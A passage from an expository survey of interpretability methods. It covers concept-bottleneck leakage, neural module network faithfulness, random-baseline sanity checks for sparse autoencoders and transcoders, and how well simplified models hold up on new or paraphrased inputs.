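This code raises the average concept loss in training only slightly, from 0.5108 for an encoder that outputs 0.60 for every bird to 0.5114, while it lowers the task loss from 0.69 to 0.02. The code can also make an expert's correction cause an error. If an expert confirms that a bird of the second species has black wings by setting the score to 1, the head's logit jumps to 80 and its correct answer becomes wrong.

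*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two 2021 studies that drew attention to the problem. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a score, to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while relying on features unrelated to it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the head use information about other concepts or about the task itself. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a network encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the name helps it predict "male".

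### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two measures of leakage. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a score carries about the answer, beyond that in the true concept. In the example with two species, the true concept carries no information about the species, and the score carries one bit, which is enough to identify it. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that concepts carry about one another. In their experiments, these measures were better than earlier ones at predicting how models would respond to corrected concepts.

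Researchers have to estimate this information because scores vary continuously. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to estimate a similar quantity and found that the estimate's stability depended on the kind of classifier. They tested the method mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a simpler method that compares two linear classifiers, one predicting the answer from the true concepts and the other from the network's scores. If the second predicts better, this suggests leakage.

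A network can have a low leakage score without using its concepts to make decisions. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), three designs had concepts-task leakage between 0.05 and 0.11, while an energy-based design scored 0.0017 and had no measurable interconcept leakage. Its leakage was low because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. The figures come from one training run per design, but this explanation doesn't depend on their exact values.

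### Closing the leak, or living with it

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. Both species above would then have a score of 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an "ad-hoc" version of an information bottleneck, a method that keeps information about a chosen factor and compresses the rest. Rounding works best if researchers also train the encoder on concepts alone, because an encoder trained together with the head could still convey the species through systematic mistakes, such as marking one of the two as lacking black wings.

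Parisini and colleagues compared these designs on an artificial task where the answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. With rounding and separate training, the scores for the first concept mostly followed that concept. When training gave the concept loss very little weight, those scores resembled the answer more than the concept. Other causes of leakage include a head unsuited to the task and a concept list that omits something important.

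If the list of concepts is incomplete, leakage is hard to remove without losing accuracy. For example, doctors may need to know whether a cancer has spread, which a local biopsy cannot show. If a network is trained to recommend treatment from concepts that describe only the biopsy, it could store other clues about the spread in its score for tumour grade. This might improve its recommendations, but a doctor who corrected the grade would also disturb the information about the spread.

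Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are normally incomplete, so some leakage is benign. When a bird classifier was given fewer concepts, designs that limited leakage lost the most accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage but also training the network to answer correctly when someone sets every concept to its true value. In the two-species example, this training would penalise a head that named the first species whenever an expert confirmed black wings.

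This may produce a useful classifier, but one can no longer claim that the concepts account for its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a network without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when its concepts are incomplete. That seems too strong for a network whose head receives only rounded concepts, because its answers depend only on those concepts, even if the answers are poor.

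### Modules that skip their named steps

A neural module network turns a sentence into a small program and runs a trained module for each step. To check "All the dogs are black" against a photograph, it finds the dogs, filters out those that aren't black, and compares the number of dogs before and after filtering. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested whether the modules performed these steps. In one case, the network correctly answered "false", but its "find" module had missed a dog that wasn't black, apparently because it was also doing the filtering.

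For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected. The module score in the table combines the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of correct boxes that the module selected. The highest achievable score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from boxes that another system had proposed. The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, so faulty programs cannot explain the low scores.

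| Version | Accuracy of answers | Module score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" trained on labelled examples | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module's words also encoded separately | 68.7% | 0.47 |

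The version with the most accurate answers had the least faithful modules. Its counting module received visual information about the objects as well as the selection, so it could do the earlier modules' work itself. The two simpler counting modules did not receive this visual information, so the earlier modules had to make a better selection.

The network's representation of a word may also include information from other words. In "red car", the representation of "car" may include "red", so a module meant to find cars may find only red ones. Subramanian and colleagues reduced this problem by blanking out the other words before encoding those a module needed. Together with the labelled examples, this raised the module score from 0.28 to 0.47. The final version answered questions 2.5 percentage points less accurately than the version with the flexible counting module.

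On questions about written passages, training some modules to output the right numbers and dates reduced the average error in module outputs from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. In a version trained without example programs, removing a module that could answer questions directly reduced module error from 9.5 to 6.9, but also lowered the score for correct answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

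Faithfulness also depended on which modules were available. When the researchers removed the sorting and comparison modules, the module meant to find every touchdown in a report had to pick out the longest one itself. A module can therefore end up doing something other than its named job because the program lacks a step that the task requires.

### Designs that keep the two questions apart

To explain an existing network, a researcher should freeze its weights and train only the parts that connect or read from the proposed modules. For concepts, they could train a small encoder to predict only the concepts from the frozen activations, and separately train a head to perform the task from the concepts' true values. This would show whether the activations contain enough information about the concepts to support the task, but showing that the original network uses the concepts requires intervening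 on its own activations.

The interface should also be narrow, because a wide one can carry undeclared information. Ten concepts rounded to 0 or 1 can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, while ten scores with two decimal places can distinguish about 10²⁰. Keeping a counting module small similarly limits what it can compute. If narrowing the interface lowers accuracy, either the wide version relied on undeclared information or the narrow one discarded something the proposed account needs, so the researcher has to examine what was lost.

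The most useful comparison is a network with modules assigned at random, matched for the number and size of modules, the interface, and the amount of data and training. If the proposed modules reach 95% accuracy and random ones reach 94%, the proposed division accounts for about one percentage point, and training could have produced the rest with almost any division. For concept bottlenecks, researchers have used a related control in which the head receives only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage.

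## Random controls and networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can check a faithfulness test by comparing the proposed modules with randomly assigned ones. The random structure cannot be right, so they look at whether the score falls. They can also apply a method to a network whose mechanism they already know and see whether the method recovers it.

A random control shows how strongly a good score supports a decomposition. Suppose a decomposition is equally likely to be correct or random, and 90% of correct ones would pass a test. If 10% of random ones would also pass, a pass raises the probability that the decomposition is correct from 50% to 90%. If 85% of random ones would pass, it raises the probability only to 51%. Controls of this kind showed that flexible maps could align algorithms with untrained language models, and that masks could turn random networks into image classifiers.

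### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran random controls on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose activations have 2,304 entries. They also trained three baselines with random parts:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so training can only adjust when each feature is active.
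- The frozen encoder has random activation patterns. Training adjusts only the threshold for activity and the directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move a little. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several common tests. To test interpretability, one language model described a feature from passages that activate it, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, then measures how well that feature alone predicts the property. Guessing scores 0.5 on both tests.

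In causal editing, researchers copy some of the features for "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris. The language model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the edit makes the intended change and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

The baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

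### Which baseline earned which score

No single baseline achieved all of these results. The table lists the scores for one type of autoencoder with about 160 active features. They include explained variance, which is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
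| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on causal editing. The 0.73 on causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is only partly random and can still partly align with real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas two random directions of this length typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given real feature lying within reach of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the decoder almost certainly can't match a given feature exactly.

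Limiting this freedom lowered causal editing scores more than probing scores. As the required similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.95, probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637, while causal editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681. With completely frozen directions, causal editing fell to about 0.56. Causal editing seems to depend on learned directions, although a small learned component is enough for a good score.

The causal editing scale is also misleading, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. It would never move Paris to Japan, but it would leave every other fact alone. In a second language model, Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. In that model and in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, trained autoencoders barely improved on doing nothing, so the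 small gap between them and the baselines is uninformative.

The frozen encoder is the strictest control for interpretability, because the score depends on when a feature is active and the other two baselines can learn when to activate their features. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88.

"Match" therefore overstates the overall result. Over three training runs each, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But it still matters that the gaps are small. On probing, entirely random directions kept 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing (0.192 out of 0.221). Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will track sentiment by chance.

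Residual performance has a similar weakness. When Korznikov and colleagues inserted the reconstructions into the language model and measured its loss, the soft-frozen decoder did about as well as fully trained autoencoders of an older design, and sometimes better.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead and trained ordinary autoencoders on its activations. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some randomised versions had the weights from before training. In others, fresh random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones replaced either all the weights or all except the embeddings.

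Another control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, which should have made the features uninterpretable.

A language model scored each feature by using the feature's description to judge whether marked tokens in some passages activated it. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that this kind of score separated trained from random networks.

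A likely explanation is that text already has the structure that autoencoders look for, and random layers preserve it. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list with few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

so the same few entries now describe the output, with new directions. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "cat" in a random network because "cat" always produces a similar activation. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser than before, but they leave open which effect matters more.

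The entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens did distinguish trained networks from random ones. This entropy is zero if the feature activates only on "cat", and log 4, or about 1.39, if its activation is spread equally over four tokens. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract things. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way, so their readable features were mostly detectors for one or a few tokens.

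This experiment could not test residual performance because a random language model predicts text terribly even with its own activations, leaving no performance for a reconstruction to preserve.

### What the controls count against

If random and trained dictionaries score similarly, the score does not support the trained ones, but it gives no reason to think they are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones. Their entropy results suggest that autoencoders do find more in trained transformers, and they cite an earlier study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones.

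The experiments also differ in whether they randomise the dictionary's directions or the network's weights. Random directions can match the network's own features only by luck. But a network with random weights still performs a simple computation, and Heap and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder might describe it faithfully. A "cat" feature in a random network may therefore be a correct description, though it would be a mistake to present it as something the network learned.

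Studies that relied only on these scores have weaker evidence for their conclusions. Shi and colleagues put more trust in interventions, but the causal editing results show that interventions need controls too. In that test, researchers train a mask to choose which features to copy, so the mask may account for some of the success. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new autoencoder and reporting the gap on each test separately. They did not test transcoders and don't claim that transcoders would show the same gaps.

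*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) applies the same principle to repeated training runs. It compares the similarity between two learned dictionaries with the similarity expected from random ones. With limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving, making training look finished, while the similarity between the learned directions was still within 1.5% of the random value.

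### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, then made each activation by adding about 20 of them with different strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. For each true direction, the researchers measured its cosine similarity to the closest learned direction.

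When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only three of the 3,200 feature directions with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. TopK keeps a fixed number of features on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The researchers suspect that TopK's stricter rule left it less room to find alternative solutions.

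In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. Each of the four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The frequencies help explain how the score can be so high when recovery is so poor. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity. An autoencoder that finds them and roughly approximates the rest can explain most of the variance without identifying the other 92%. Failing to find rare features barely lowers explained variance, even though those features might matter to a researcher searching for unusual behaviour.

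Features occurred independently in this simplified test. The researchers argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. But the simplified test may have been unusually hard in one respect. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, reading one feature picks up interference from the others of about 45% of its size. With 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the interference would be about 26%.

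TopK's success is also hard to extend to real activations, where its frozen baselines did about as well as the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its advantage is an artefact of the synthetic data. But by their own argument, these scores can't show whether an autoencoder has found the right features, so TopK might have recovered more of Gemma's features than the other types without the tests detecting it.

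### A transcoder that memorises an input

An autoencoder that misses features describes a network incompletely. A transcoder can also invent a mechanism, as Olah showed with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so for an input of −0.4 the two terms are 0 and 0.4. Most of the inputs are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learned almost exactly the features in the formula.

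Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, using the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. This feature responds to p and outputs p, although the layer itself treats p like any other input. The ordinary features for the first three positions also shifted so that they were inactive on p.

A version with made-up weights shows the effect. It has no negative inputs, so it needs only one ordinary feature per position. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the ordinary feature for the first position changes from ReLU(x₁) to ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and those for the other two positions change in the same way.

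| First three inputs | Correct output | Memorising feature | Transcoder's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 1, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56, 0.4, 0.4 |

The transcoder is correct on the repeated point and whenever only one of the three inputs is nonzero. If each input is nonzero 5% of the time, two or more are nonzero together in fewer than 1% of ordinary examples, so training rarely penalises the errors in the last two rows.

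The penalty on active features rewards memorisation. If the transcoder memorises the repeated point p, it can handle p with one active feature instead of three, which reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.1 when p makes up 5% of the data. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how strong the penalty was. Real networks probably memorise some of their training data, in which case a memorising feature would be correct. Finding such a feature in a transcoder is not enough to show whether the original layer has one.

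Comparing Jacobians reveals the difference at p itself, where both outputs are the same. In the invented version, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 changes the layer's output to (1.1, 1, 1), but changes the transcoder's to (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). For these three positions, the two tables of slopes are

layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Six entries differ by 1, so the squared difference is 6.

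Calculating the full tables for a large layer would take a huge amount of computation, so Olah instead multiplies both tables by a random list v and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. If v contains three random signs, the squared difference is 12 when all three agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is again 6.

Adding this penalty to the training loss removed the memorising feature, but the ordinary features for the three positions remained slightly distorted. The penalty may work less well on a trained layer, because this layer was an exact formula whose slopes a good transcoder could copy perfectly.

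### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found a different error in a network with two layers. The network receives four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The researchers set its weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

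If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The second step therefore depends on the results of the first.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, learned the two steps. A cross-layer transcoder, whose early features can contribute directly to later layers, also reproduced both layers perfectly. But when the penalty on active features was strong enough, it had no active features in the second layer, and eight first-layer features produced the output of both layers. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is "yes", and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected pairs that did not differ.

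The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A researcher reading its graph would conclude that the inputs determine the answer directly, without e, f, g and h. Erasing those four values before the second layer uses them breaks the real network, but the transcoder's early features would still write the answer.

The usual penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of all the directions that a feature writes to. A feature that writes one unit to each of nine layers has a penalty of √9, or 3, while nine separate features that each write one unit to one layer have a total penalty of 9. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers therefore adds little to the penalty. Penalizing each layer separately should remove this advantage, but someone who tried this on a version of Qwen 3 reported little change in how active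 features were distributed over the layers.

Some evidence points to the same tendency in real language models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". The ordinary transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, assisted by a few features specific to the licence. The cross-layer transcoder showed mostly direct links from individual tokens, as if the model had memorised the text. Suppressing two of the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead. In a made-up licence, suppressing them made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely. Both results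 favour the explanation based on general verb features. The researchers concede that they don't know the mechanism, so the cross-layer transcoder could be right.

One reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. A researcher on the project replied that two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model calculated an answer or recalled it, even if every output is correct.

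### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Some networks are small enough for researchers to examine every possible explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

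(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The study first ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. It then found 45,543 ways to label these circuits' neurons with logical operations consistent with their activations, an average of about 536 per circuit. Working in the other direction, it took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate values. It found 159 assignments that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

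More than one label can fit a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron matches OR on every input if activations above 0.25 count as true, and AND on every input if the threshold is 0.75.

This also suggests that the total overstates the disagreement. The neuron is adding its inputs, and the two labels are rough descriptions of that one operation. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in parts that have no effect, since the study counted every working circuit, not just the smallest. But the two formulas above require different intermediate values, and the tests did not distinguish between them. The study also found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

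Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The search skipped the larger circuits, so these counts are too low. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations.

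Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Several incompatible accounts may all be useful if each predicts how the network responds to changes. For readers who want the one true mechanism, the study suggests stricter requirements, such as accounting for every part of the network and showing that any omitted part has no effect.

### Compiled programs and planted circuits

Enumeration is impossible in larger networks, so researchers also build networks whose mechanism they know in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow chosen circuits. The training method is a stricter form of interchange intervention training that also discourages parts of the network outside the circuit from affecting the output.

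Compiled networks have the clearest ground truth, but their weights look little like those of a trained network. A method may do well on them because each variable is stored in its own place. Networks with planted circuits have more natural weights, but their ground truth is only as reliable as the training that implanted the circuit. Even in a compiled network, the ground truth can depend on the test. Miller and colleagues found a connection that mattered under zero ablation but not under resampling.

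Failure in a small network is usually more informative than success. If a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step in a two-layer network and still achieve perfect reconstruction, then perfect reconstruction can't guarantee that it has kept the steps in a larger one. But the failure doesn't show how often this happens. A lookup table can easily hold sixteen inputs, but 30 binary variables have more than a billion combinations, so a transcoder for a larger network may have to follow more of the real computation.

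Wider networks had more explanations and networks trained on more tasks had fewer, so the evidence is also mixed on whether large language models, which are both wide and trained on many tasks, would have multiple explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a larger network on more realistic data, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers alone, with three neurons in each hidden layer, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

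## Tests on unfamiliar and altered inputs

Researchers usually don't know a network's mechanism in advance, so they can't check a decomposition against it. They can compare the decomposition with the target model on inputs that weren't used to build the decomposition. Agreement on the data used to build it is weak evidence because fitting or pruning selects parts that produce that agreement. Held-out data of the same kind doesn't help when the features a false rule uses always occur together with the ones the target model uses, as with the pruned pronoun circuits.

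In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of open and closed brackets and correct nesting, or had neither, so a model could learn to check either property. The two rules give different answers on strings with equal numbers of open and closed brackets but incorrect nesting.

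| String | Equal numbers | Correct nesting | Starts with an open bracket | Used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ( ) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ( ) ) | no | no | yes | yes |
| ) ) ( ( | yes | no | no | no |
| ) ( | yes | no | yes | no |

Every model was at least 99% accurate on held-out strings of the familiar kind. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting, one group of models mostly followed the counting rule and another mostly followed the nesting rule. A small third group used only the first bracket. Accuracy on familiar strings did not predict which group a model belonged to.

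### Simplified attention in a bracket-matching network

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of whether simplified models stay faithful on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, up to 10 levels deep, and scored how well the models predicted closing brackets. The first attention layer seems to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second uses this depth to find the open bracket that needs closing.

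An attention layer gives each position a query and a key, and attends most strongly where a query matches a key. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- Projection keeps only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the best-matching position and none to the others.

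The researchers fitted the projections and clusters to 1,000 training sentences, while one-hot attention needs no data. They then compared the simplified models with the original on three kinds of sentence: those with a familiar structure but different bracket types (for example, "{ ( ) }" has the same structure as "( { } )"), those with new structures, and those with brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

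The simplified model, with queries and keys cut from 32 dimensions to four, matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of the familiar structures. Agreement fell considerably on new structures, although the original model still handled them almost perfectly. Clustering produced a similar gap. A researcher who used either simplification to predict the network's performance on new sentences would have underestimated it.

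The errors suggest that the simplification lost information about a bracket's exact depth. The simplified models often attended to a bracket whose depth was wrong by two. The queries and keys strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even, but the network encodes the exact depth more weakly. A simple sentence may have only one open bracket at an odd depth, so knowing that the depth is odd is enough to find it. More complicated sentences require the exact depth.

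The new structures were fairly ordinary. Almost any fresh sentence from the training distribution has a structure the model has never seen, and results on such sentences were nearly identical to those on long sentences with new structures. The familiar test sentences were also much shorter than the training sentences, with at most 30 tokens. Length cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap also appeared on new structures of at most 32 tokens. But the near-perfect score came from an unusually easy test, and a fresh sample from the training distribution would have exposed the problem.

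One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, doing slightly better than the original model on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate. It matched the original closely on familiar and new structures. The original sometimes attended most strongly to the correct bracket but gave enough attention to others to get the answer wrong. One-hot attention kept only the strongest connection, so it avoided some of the mistakes that a faithful account should have reproduced.

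### From Java to other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets up to three levels deep, then simplified one attention head at a time by projecting its queries and keys. The simplified models agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, even on characters that the original predicted correctly. There was no discernible gap on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

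The gap was largest for tasks that depend on one specific piece of earlier text, such as repeating a variable name. When the researchers simplified a head that seemed to copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. Predictions of spaces and Java keywords were affected less.

Simplified models do not diverge from the originals on every kind of unfamiliar input. In another experiment, transformers trained to turn instructions into commands were tested on new combinations containing the verb "jump". The simplifications were as accurate on these as on familiar instructions, probably because the network represented "jump" much like the other verbs. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part of a small model at a time, so their results do not establish how large the gaps would be for a full decomposition of a large language model.

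### Trained replacements on new kinds of text

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also depend on the data used to train them. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested autoencoders on a model that processes images and text. They recovered a competitive share of the loss on held-out data similar to their training data, which was mostly image captions. When they were inserted at every token position on harder multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell close to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. The paper suggests that the change in data may explain the drop. But the two tests also used different measures. Loss recovered was calculated against zero ablation, a lenient baseline, so the autoencoders may have been worse on captions than their score suggested.

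*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested replacements on web text newer than the target model, financial filings and prompts designed to induce false answers. Inserting a transcoder into GPT-2 changed the average loss by 0.028, 0.020 and 0.047 respectively. These changes are small, but the rest of the network was intact. The main comparison also lacks a score on familiar text, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the new data.

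Refitting part of the transcoder gives better evidence that the data mattered. Lim and colleagues left the transcoder's features active as before but refitted the directions they write to, using about 2,000 activations from the new text. On the prompts designed to induce false answers, the change in loss fell from 0.047 to 0.001. The old directions had apparently missed something that the network uses on such prompts. But this again tests a replacement on the kind of data it was built for, so the good score needs support from a test on different data.

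Lim and colleagues use "faithfulness gap" for a different quantity, the distance between the main directions in the transcoder's output and those in the network's activations. When they closed this gap entirely but left out the rest of the repair, a score for how much the top features matter to the output fell from 0.74 to 0.44. A replacement can therefore cover the right directions but combine them badly.

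*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) offers less direct evidence, because its test on altered inputs compared classifiers and did not run the network through the autoencoder features. On eight datasets with altered inputs, such as text in another language, classifiers built on those features often did worse than ordinary classifiers built on the activations. This counts against the hope that the features would carry over better to new data.

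### How far features change under paraphrase

Changes that keep the meaning of a sentence are a milder test than new kinds of text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such changes to test autoencoders and transcoders for five families of language model. The mildest change replaces one word with a synonym, and in the strongest, a language model rephrases the sentence. They compare the 20 most active features before and after each change and measure overlap as for the pruned modules, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The table gives the average over all layers.

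| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rephrasing | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

For the Gemma 2 2B transcoder, an overlap of 0.57 means that about 14 or 15 of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.31 means that 9 or 10 do.

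These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for a sentence's paraphrases and built a box from the lowest and highest value of each entry. If two paraphrases have activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which neither paraphrase produced. An optimiser then searched the box for the point that changed the top features most. Like the adversarial masks on weights, this search measures a worst case, and actual paraphrases might change the features much less.

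### Why the target model has to take the same test

Even a large change in features doesn't show that a replacement is unfaithful, because the target model's computation may have changed too. Ladner and Althoff found that the target model's next-token prediction changed on 21% of the mildest paraphrases. They acknowledge that a faithful replacement should change when the target model's computation does, and they attribute much of the remaining instability of their improved autoencoders to the target model.

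The 21% doesn't account for all the changes in features, since it comes from actual paraphrases while the overlaps come from the worst points in the boxes. An unchanged prediction also doesn't mean that the activations inside the network stayed the same. The fair comparison is the gap between the target model and the decomposed model when both receive the same altered input. An invented example with a single output shows why:

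| | Output on the original sentence | Output on the paraphrase | Gap on the paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target layer | 3.0 | 5.0 | |
| Replacement whose features change | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Replacement whose features stay the same | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

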